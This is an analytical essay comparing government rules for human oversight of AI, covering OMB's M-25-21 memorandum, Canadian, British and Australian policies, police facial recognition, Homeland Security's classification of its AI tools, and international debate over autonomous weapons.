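OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) divides uses of AI into those that are high-impact and those that are not, without scoring them. The previous memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for uses that affect the public's rights and safety. M-25-21 gathers such uses into a single category and puts much more weight on rapid adoption.

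OMB considers AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil liberties and privacy, on access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, and on health, critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. As in Canada, an agency can't avoid the category by pointing to a human reviewer, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

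The memorandum also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume high-impact when AI serves as a principal basis for the decision. They include biometric identification in law enforcement, one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and decisions on benefits. The list also sensibly includes translation that directly informs an agency's decision, since an asylum seeker can lose a case over one mistranslated date.

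The watchlist camera from the border example appears on this list, but "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The border agency might say that an alert only prompts the officer to look, and the officer then decides based on the passport and the traveller's answers. The traveller's lawyer could reply that the officer would not have stopped the traveller without the alert. Both could be right, because the alert may be a principal basis for the stop but a minor one for the later decision to refuse entry. The Department of Homeland Security has to settle such questions for its own tools.

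When a use of AI is high-impact, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and give users and the public a way to comment. Four other requirements more directly concern the people around the system.

The first is that operators must get enough periodic training and assessment to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The memorandum adds that the training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it. A general online course about AI, for example, would not teach a border officer how low sun affects the camera.

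Agencies must also ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". The memorandum does not define "suitable" or require a person to make the final decision, a requirement Canada imposes from Level III up. An agency could therefore have an officer approve each match or merely watch the system operate.

Where practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices, a high-impact system must have an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Waiting for a person's approval would defeat its purpose, but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

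Finally, people affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process, which saves money and spares people from learning a new procedure. The value of an appeal depends on whether the official hearing it can find out what the AI contributed, and officials used to a process that predates the system may not think to ask.

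Agencies had until 3 April 2026, 365 days from 3 April 2025, to document these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. There are exceptions for waivers and for small, short pilots that the agency's chief AI officer has certified.

Outsiders can check some of this. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and, until 2036, a compliance plan every two years. They must also publish a summary of each decision to treat a listed use as not high-impact. A journalist could learn from these documents that an agency had exempted its face-matching tool, and why. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, and it doesn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments, as Canada does, or to report how often staff override a system.

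### Britain's move from prior to later human involvement

In the fourth of its ten principles, the UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) advises civil servants to have meaningful human control at the right stages. A person should validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. But nobody can check each chatbot reply while a member of the public waits, so those responsible should focus on testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. Users should also be able to report a bad answer and trigger a human review.

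British law on automated decisions largely followed Article 22 of the GDPR, with its short list of exceptions, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules. The new rules, in force since February 2026, let organisations make significant decisions without human involvement on almost any ordinary lawful basis. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive information, such as health data or facial data used to identify someone.

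In exchange, the organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. A nominal signature should therefore not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

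For a routine benefit decision, this means a person reviews the decision after it is made instead of before. Supporters can argue that staff can then focus on disputed cases, while everyone else gets a quicker answer. But some people with a good case won't dispute the decision. A claimant who has moved house may not see the letter, and one who is ill may not have the energy to reply. Canada's Level III rule would protect both without requiring them to act, provided the officer reads the file.

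The Playbook and the Act also differ somewhat. A department that let software refuse a benefit on its own and offered a human review afterwards could comply with the Act but depart from the Playbook's advice that people validate high-risk decisions. A court would apply the Act over the Playbook, but a minister or a parliamentary committee could still ask why the department had ignored its own government's guidance.

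### Named officials in Australia

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which began in September 2024, required each agency it covered to designate accountable officials. These officials were responsible for carrying out the policy, coordinating with the rest of government and reporting new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the policy. They didn't have to be responsible for individual AI systems, so an agency could have an accountable official for AI policy but nobody responsible for a specific system, such as a face-matching tool.

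The policy's second version took effect in December 2025, with some duties phased in later. It adds requirements that each AI use in scope have an accountable owner, an entry in an internal register and an impact assessment. A use is in scope if it could cause more than insignificant harm, will materially influence administrative decisions, or could significantly affect the public without human review. Very expensive projects are also in scope.

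If a system has a named owner, investigators know whom to question first when something goes wrong, but that doesn't ensure that anyone reviews a particular case. The owner of a benefits system might spend an hour a month on a performance report. This is oversight over the loop, and the owner would need additional arrangements to catch a single wrong refusal.

### What the OECD and UNESCO recommend

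International guidance is general because it has to suit countries with very different administrations. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, call for safeguards suited to the context, such as human agency and oversight. They also recommend mechanisms, where appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This recommendation is close to the American idea of a fail-safe.

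The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines government use of AI in functions such as tax, justice and public services. It recommends guardrails alongside what it calls enablers, including data, skills and money. It warns of harm both from using AI badly and from failing to adopt AI that would help. The second warning matters for oversight because review requirements so heavy that an office's backlog never shrinks also harm the people waiting.

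UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, is more explicit about delegation. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it is effective, but says they may cede control only in limited contexts. People must make that choice themselves, and they keep ultimate responsibility. As a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

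Under this rule, a government could let software renew a permit without a clerk, as long as officials had decided to allow it and remained responsible. UNESCO doesn't specify how limited the context must be or who checks that somebody made the choice. An agency can also cede control gradually. If visa officers start by reading every file and, two years later, open only those the software marks for refusal, no one may ever have decided that the software should approve the rest.

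### What triggers oversight

| Instrument | What triggers human oversight | Who applies the test first |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Any use in an administrative decision triggers an assessment; a score above 50% requires a human final decision | The department |
| OMB's memorandum | The output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety | The agency |
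| UK AI Playbook | AI influences a high-risk decision | The team using the AI |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | The organisation that decides |
| Australia's policy | Possible harm, influence on administrative decisions, high cost or effects on the public without human review | The agency |
| OECD principles | A system risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | Those who develop or run the system |
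| UNESCO recommendation | People consider ceding control to AI | Governments and the bodies that use AI |

These triggers can lead to different results for the same tool, such as the language model that summarises a traveller's file for the border officer. A Canadian agency would probably have to assess the model, because it supports an administrative decision. An American agency would first ask whether the summary was a principal basis for the decision, and might conclude that it wasn't if officers routinely opened the file. In Britain, the rules on automated decisions would not apply as long as the officer was meaningfully involved. An Australian agency would ask whether the summary materially influenced the outcome.

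Canada's trigger is the hardest to avoid because it depends on where the department uses the tool. The American and Australian tests depend instead on how much staff rely on the tool, and that reliance can grow after launch without any change to the software. An officer who opens every file in the first week may open one in twenty by the end of the year. The summary would then be a principal basis for the decision, but an agency that classified the tool before launch wouldn't notice unless it reassessed it.

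### Departments that grade their own systems

In all of these schemes, the body that wants to use the system makes the first judgement about how dangerous it is, and has a reason to rate the danger low. In Canada, a programme manager whose project scores 49 per cent can launch without the deputy head's approval under the 2023 text and can let the system decide alone. At 51 per cent, the manager needs that approval and enough officers to decide every case.

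The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option on its questionnaire when they don't know an answer. A department that has never checked its data for bias may therefore get a lower score than one that has checked and found a problem. The rule may be meant to stop guesses from inflating scores early in the design, but counting an unknown as a high risk until someone finds the answer would be safer, especially in the second assessment, just before launch.

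Canada has checks on self-assessment. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge the answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* directs departments to consult colleagues in privacy, security, law, data ethics and equity before they adopt AI. Expert review is the strongest check, although departments select their own reviewers. It begins only at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, so a project that a department has wrongly placed at Level I misses the review that might have exposed the mistake.

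The 2024 draft would have strengthened that review by having experts examine the impact assessment along with the system. The Government of Canada also proposed that senior officials send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary before launch explaining how the use of the system is fair and effective, and that the Secretariat monitor implementation across government. These additions are useful, but they wouldn't require an independent expert to review a Level I project.

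The American arrangement has a similar gap, because a use that the agency has already classified as ordinary doesn't get an independent reviewer. High-impact uses do need one, who must come from inside the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The chief AI officer is meant to both promote adoption and oversee compliance with the risk rules, and these duties will sometimes conflict. OMB also requires agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission the AI serves. These officials will know the work well, but they will also have targets to meet.

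The American memorandum handles listed uses better because it presumes they are high-impact. An official who believes that a face-matching tool is not high-impact must say so in writing and notify the chief AI officer, who can overrule the judgement at any time. OMB can ask to see the written judgement, and the agency must normally publish a summary. This won't stop a determined agency, but it makes a doubtful classification visible and links it to an official. Uses outside the fifteen categories are not presumed high-impact.

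Defenders of self-classification reply that departments are more likely to follow proportionate rules. If a claims-ranking tool needed the same approvals as a visa refusal system, managers would have a strong reason to call it an ordinary spreadsheet or abandon it. Staff who must approve hundreds of trivial outputs may also start approving serious ones out of habit. OMB adopts this reasoning when it calls for the minimum number of requirements necessary for trustworthy use, in a form that agencies can understand and implement. The EU gives the argument some support, since it delayed its duties for high-risk systems after lawmakers conceded that the burden was heavier than they had expected.

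The reply is plausible, but it is a prediction about how officials behave. Testing it would require comparing how often departments comply with graded and uniform rules, and counting the systems they never declare under either. High compliance alone wouldn't confirm the prediction, because a department can put every project at Level I and still comply perfectly.

Proportionate oversight also doesn't require departments to grade their own projects. A government could keep four levels and have someone else check the grades. Checking every project centrally would be slow, and a central team would know less about visa processing than the visa office does. Instead, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which already oversees compliance with the directive, could draw a random sample of Level I and II projects each year, score them again independently and publish the differences. Knowing about the sample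 would give departments a reason to answer the questionnaire honestly, and the claims-ranking tool could still go ahead without a deputy head's signature.

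## The officer's decision as the safeguard in policing and border control

Many police forces and border agencies treat AI as a source of leads. Software flags a face, an address or a movement near a fence, and a trained officer decides what to do and answers for the decision. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing in Britain, endorses live facial recognition on similar terms in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), with a police officer making the final decision and legal safeguards and independent oversight in place.

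### The case for relying on the officer

Officers have always worked with unreliable information. An anonymous caller may have a grudge, and a witness may remember a green car as blue. Police take calls without requiring proof that they are accurate, but the law limits what an officer may do on the strength of a call. Supporters of the officer's role would treat a watchlist match the same way. A false match that leads to a polite question delays the traveller by a few minutes, while ignoring a correct one could let a wanted man board a ferry.

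The officer also holds the power of arrest personally. In English law, an officer who arrests someone without a warrant must have reasonable grounds for suspicion in their own mind. The officer may rely on information from a colleague or a database, but must judge whether it is enough.

The officer knows things that the software does not take into account. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why relying on both can work for a tool with one narrow task. Testers have measured the accuracy of the tool's score, so the officer does not have to check how the tool reached it, only whether it makes sense given everything else the officer knows. At the border, that includes the passport and the traveller's account of where he has been.

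The number of alerts can also be small enough for officers to check carefully. In four operations in Southampton, police scanned 61,394 faces, which led to 20 confirmed alerts and nine arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. That is about five confirmed alerts per operation, not counting any that officers dismissed.

The comparison with tips has limits. A detective can ask a caller how he knows, and learns over the years which informants to distrust, but can't question a similarity score. A fault in a popular algorithm can also mislead many more officers than a bad informant would, because it affects every force that uses the algorithm. Officers therefore need to know more about a matching tool than about a caller, and someone else has to test it for them.

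### What the INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit asks for

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, publish a voluntary toolkit on responsible AI for police agencies around the world. Their *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) defines human control and oversight as people's ability and opportunity to adequately supervise, engage and interfere with a system. Agencies should check that the software has the functions people need to stay in charge, and that the organisation gives people the last word on certain decisions. Those people must understand the system and be independent.

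In their toolkit, INTERPOL and UNICRI generally advise against systems that make decisions about the real world and act on them without human supervision. They hold staff "ultimately responsible for any decisions taken with the assistance of AI". This is close to the view that the officer is the safeguard, but they also say the agency should have independent third parties test a system before buying it, monitor its accuracy afterwards, and train staff to interpret and question its output.

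The agency's choices can determine whether the officer gets a useful lead. INTERPOL and UNICRI note that some facial recognition systems exceed 99 per cent accuracy in ideal conditions but fall below 80 per cent with poor images, such as side views. They add that a higher threshold for a match produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. The officer at the passport queue usually controls neither the camera's position nor the threshold.

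The toolkit also addresses the loss of skill. INTERPOL and UNICRI want recruits to maintain policing abilities that don't depend on AI, even where using AI has become standard practice. In London, the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, according to data reported in the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Software made 2,126 of the identifications and people made the other 80 per cent, though the figures don't show how many of the rest the software could have found. The data was obtained by Mike Neville, a former Met detective who has a stake in the unit he founded for "super recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces. Still, the figures suggest the force depends heavily on people who are good at comparing faces, and an officer needs the same skill to reject a false match.

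### British police guidance and the problem of summaries

Each police force in Britain largely decides for itself how to buy, test and use AI. The National Police Chiefs' Council has a covenant on AI, and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has issued guidance. The New Statesman reports that police advocates argue the covenant and a code of practice on surveillance cameras are enough to regulate live facial recognition. Critics reply that the public has to rely on police assurances where the law is unclear.

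Relins and Birks say the council and the college both frame AI safety in terms of accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. They credit the college with engaging seriously with general-purpose AI, but argue that even the better guidance falls back on expert evaluation and human review, remedies that suit narrow tools.

In a preprint awaiting peer review, Relins and Birks argue that a police force using a language model to summarise case files can save time or have meaningful human oversight, but not both. The model does the analyst's own work, so to find a mistake, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. A reviewer who can do this didn't need the summary, and without doing it, no reviewer has really checked the model's work. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can show how it behaves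 in specific policing tasks.

The dilemma doesn't fully apply to some tasks, because checking a summary can be much quicker than writing one. If a summary gives a page number for each conviction, an officer can turn to the page. But page numbers won't reveal what the summary left out, such as an acquittal, so the officer will catch invented facts more easily than missing ones. A force could let officers use summaries to find documents in a file, but require them to read the relevant ones before acting against anyone.

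### How "lead only" rules work

An "investigative lead only" rule lets police use a facial match to decide whom to investigate, but doesn't let them treat the match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. Under a strict version of the rule, a search for a burglar caught on camera would work like this:

1. The software compares the burglar's image with a database and returns the most similar faces, with scores.
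2. A trained examiner compares the images and either rejects all the candidates or passes one to the investigator as a possible match.
3. The investigator looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the man's face, such as his phone's location or stolen goods in his possession.
4. The investigator arrests him only if that evidence supports the match, and records the search and the evidence.

Arithmetic shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose a database holds photographs of five million people, and the software wrongly matches the burglar's image to one person in a million. A search would return about five innocent people on average, whether or not the burglar was in the database. If he was in it and the software found him, he would be one of about six candidates. An investigator who knew only the one-in-a-million error rate could badly overestimate the chance that a given candidate was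 guilty.

A second look at the photographs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software selected the candidates for their resemblance to the burglar. An honest examiner may well agree that an innocent man looks like him. A line-up that includes that man has the same weakness. Biometric Update reports that after officers arrested a Southampton man over a burglary in Milton Keynes, Thames Valley Police said the officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. Such an assessment could satisfy a rule that only bans arrests based "solely" on a match, so a useful rule would specify what counts as additional evidence.

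According to the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, Britain's policing inspectorate found that some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate and made no follow-up inquiries. The inspectors also found that forces weren't recording how they used facial recognition on stored images. Without such records, a supervisor can't tell whether officers are treating matches as leads.

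The rule that a match is only a lead protects people less when the camera is live. A border officer has to stop the traveller to investigate a watchlist match, so the first intrusion comes before any other evidence. In practice, the traveller may have to prove that he isn't the man on the list. The rule can still prevent a false match from resulting in an arrest, provided the officer doesn't treat nervousness or a refusal to answer as confirmation.

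### Britain's planned law on facial recognition

Police in England and Wales use facial recognition under a mixture of common law powers, data protection law and codes of practice. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a House of Lords committee that these already provide a legal basis, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026). She wanted a new framework so that all 43 forces, of which about 18 were using live facial recognition, would apply the technology consistently. In April 2026 the High Court had dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live recognition, finding that the policy placed sufficient legal constraints on officers.

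The government consulted on new legislation from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies. A single oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to follow a new statutory code of practice and show that independent testers had checked their tools for bias.

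The law would let police use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. Twelve rights groups want a stricter test, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. They would require police to justify their belief that a particular person on the watchlist will be at the location, and require a judge or independent authority to approve each deployment. Police could then no longer decide on their own to deploy the technology, but officers would still decide what to do about each alert.

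The Home Office's announcement focuses much more on where police may point cameras and who inspects them than on how an officer should check a match. It mentions the officer's final decision only in Basu's endorsement. The code of practice could fill this gap by requiring additional evidence before an arrest and a written reason for each decision. A petition by the civil rights organisation Liberty, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, goes further and calls for a named, accountable person behind every AI-assisted decision and a traceable record of how police reached it.

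The legislation was still to come in mid-November, and William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, how necessity and proportionality would be measured under the law, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

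The government also plans to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Officers would look for people trying to re-enter the country unlawfully and for undocumented people already there. This would test officers' judgement differently, because the face match can be correct when the immigration record is wrong. For example, a woman whose visa extension never reached the database could be correctly matched and still be in the country lawfully. An officer who only compared her face with the photograph would miss the error in her record.

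### The dispute over Homeland Security's classifications

In the United States, the officer's role affects which safeguards an agency must apply. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), listed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact in its January 2026 inventory, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Another 46 were in categories that federal policy presumes to be high-impact, but the department had determined that these uses were not. For most of them, its stated reason was that the tool only supports a decision.

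The department's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A use of AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety.
2. The tool produces only limited information, such as an address, an alert or a search result.
3. An officer considers this information along with other facts and decides what to do.
4. The output is therefore not a principal basis for the decision.
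5. The use is therefore not high-impact, and the department doesn't have to apply the extra safeguards.

The first premise is the federal definition, which both sides accept. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a decision can have more than one principal basis, and the officer's judgement and the alert may both be principal bases. Federal policy also doesn't exempt a use just because a person reviews its output. The department therefore has to rely on its second premise and show that the information plays only a minor part in what officers do.

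Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that AI output shapes decisions it doesn't formally make. By the time an officer sees the output, the system has selected which information to include and framed the result. The officer can't unsee it and may have no way to check it. The officer's next decision therefore rests partly on the output, even if the officer feels entirely independent.

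This shows that the output influences the decision, but not that it is a principal basis for it. A keyword search also influences which records an officer sees, so a definition that covered every influence would make almost any search tool high-impact. A more useful test is what the officer would have done without the output, and whether the officer had other grounds for acting.

Froude's own example, CBP's surveillance towers, does well on this test. The towers use AI to detect people near the border and alert agents. Froude reports that the department doesn't class the system as high-impact, on the grounds that the AI only flags things it has learned to recognise. But agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. The department could reply that agents see for themselves who is there before they arrest anyone. That is a good answer for the arrest but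 not for the decision to send a patrol, and Froude argues that even an encounter with armed agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety. The federal definition covers "decisions or actions", which favours counting the patrol as well as the arrest.

The case of ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, depends more on what officers do. The tool uses generative AI to help ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. According to FedScoop, the department's stated reason is that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and aren't a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. That may be right if officers check each address against the original record and have separate grounds for visiting, but if they go straight to the address, a wrong one could send them to another family's home. Relins and Birks would also object to treating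 ELITE as a simple address tool, because they argue that a whole system should count as general-purpose AI if a general-purpose model extracts data at any step.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has classified some of its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact and declined to do so for others, so Froude goes too far when she writes that it has declined to classify them that way. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department classed 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact in its 2025 inventory, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to compare people's faces and fingerprints with government records.

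She describes the department's defence as the claim that a human always reviews the output. That also fits the department's older reasoning better than some of its recent explanations. Just Security reported that the department used human review to keep tools out of the equivalent category under the previous administration's rules. The recent explanations for ELITE and the towers emphasise how limited the output is. That claim is easier to test, because an auditor can examine what else officers knew when they acted.

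Even the high-impact label didn't guarantee that safeguards were in place before agents used a tool. Agents began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, but in January 2026 ICE still hadn't completed its impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeals process. The department updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the federal deadline, and filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

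The same update lowered the classification of some tools. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the entries describing its safeguards. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa database in which immigration officers use facial recognition to detect fraud, saying the database is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. The department raised one tool, used for airport screening, to high-impact.

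The department could support its second premise with evidence from its own operations. For ELITE, it could publish how often officers checked an address against the original record, how often they rejected the address, and what other grounds they had for each visit. For the visa database, it could report how many applications officers refused after a face match and in how many of those cases they had independent evidence of fraud. If officers nearly always acted on the output and seldom had other grounds, the department would have to reclassify the tool.

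## Commanders' judgement or an international rule on the use of force

The AI laws of the EU and South Korea exclude defence, so the rules for weapons come from the law of war, armed forces' own policies and a long negotiation in Geneva. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to a conflict fight, already binds every armed force. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and they must take feasible precautions.

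With most weapons, a person chooses a target and then fires, but an autonomous weapon system selects a target after a commander activates it, possibly hours later and out of the commander's sight. Governments broadly agree that international humanitarian law still applies and that people remain responsible. Some, including the United States and Russia, want each state to decide how its forces control such weapons. Around 100 countries want binding international rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

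### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

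The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In the American view, the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. Its example is a defensive system against drones, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. (A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, then crashes into it.)

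The directive's design requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get operator input. The controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.

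An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.
2. Before forces receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research.

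The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including most semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles by shooting down incoming objects. The senior reviews therefore apply mainly to autonomous weapons that search for targets, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

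All the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. They know far more about its use than outsiders would, but they have the same conflict of interest as the civilian agencies that classify their own AI. They also approve a type of weapon in advance, so the commander who uses it a year later, near a village the reviewers never considered, must judge what is appropriate there.

Buyers also influence human control. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a briefing on research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which describes procurement as the phase when armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. States are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster. If a contract doesn't require a way to recall a drone, a commander with the authority to recall it may be unable to do so.

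### Allied policies and voluntary declarations

Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its operating limits in advance. Britain opposes weapons that would operate with no such involvement during their life cycle. The British phrase, like the American one, leaves the armed forces to decide how much involvement a given mission needs.

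NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Governability, the one closest to human oversight, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A commander who could switch off a malfunctioning drone would satisfy the last part. The principle is less helpful when the drone works as intended but the commander used poor judgement in deciding where to send it.

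The United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy in 2023. It is not legally binding, but more than fifty states have endorsed it. They have agreed to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons, and to train personnel to understand a system's limits and the risk of automation bias.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. About sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but neither the United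 States nor China did. Signing a voluntary text demands little of a government, so the loss of American support suggests that such declarations are less likely to develop into shared practice.

### A contract can limit what a directive allows

Directive 3000.09 binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it. A supplier who wants a firmer limit has to put it in the contract. The AI company Anthropic tried this, and the resulting dispute became public in early 2026. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, the Pentagon resisted extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and insisted on access for "any lawful use". In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon had already ordered officials to put that language into its AI contracts.

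The two sides were arguing partly about who should set limits. A government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations its forces may conduct, since voters can't remove the company's managers. The company can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit where no law specifically governs autonomous weapons. The directive requires human judgement, but it is policy, not law, so an officer who departed from it wouldn't necessarily be breaking the law.

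OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. How much this adds to existing policy depends on the contract's exact terms. If the contract follows the policy as amended, a new directive would change the limit without renegotiation. The reference to control is also a problem, because the directive's central standard is human judgement, and American diplomats have argued for years that the two are different.

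### The case for leaving control to each state

According to the Lieber Institute commentary, American delegates in Geneva repeatedly make three arguments. The first is that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that a fixed standard of control could hold forces back against enemies who don't observe one. The third is that people remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon before it is deployed.

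The United States also objects to the wording. In 2025 its delegation called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that IHL doesn't require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil society record of the talks. The delegation said that states interpret such terms differently, and it wanted the group to detail the existing legal requirements and measures that help forces meet them.

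At United Nations talks in September 2026, Israel's delegates raised the practical concern that treating "human judgment and control" as one concept invites people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, unofficial machine transcript). Israel prefers to leave room for judgement exercised through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

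The objection to a single time limit is persuasive, because the same maximum time between activation and attack would make little sense for both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a sea mine. But the objection to vague words applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed meaning either. The difference is that under the American approach, the state that uses the weapon decides what the words mean, and other states may learn its interpretation only after a strike has gone wrong.

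The argument about accountability is the weakest of the three against a treaty, because supporters of a binding rule also want commanders to remain accountable, and no rule under discussion in Geneva would transfer responsibility to a machine. In their commentary, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani are fairly sympathetic to the American approach but worry that flexible judgement can become nominal when there are many targets, as accounts of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza suggest. They recommend minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions.

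### What the Red Cross and the Secretary-General want

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a treaty that bans lethal weapons operating without human control and regulates other autonomous weapons. In a May 2025 statement reported in Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*, he called machines that can kill on their own "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". His objection is mainly moral, so making the weapons more accurate would not resolve it.

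The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting IHL, has a more detailed proposal. It doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* sets out two tiers:

- States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly.
- They would restrict all others by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

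The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains its proposed ban on weapons that fire on detecting a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but a sensor that recognises a uniform and a rifle may not detect an injury or an attempt to surrender. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. Human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, which makes such weapons very hard to justify.

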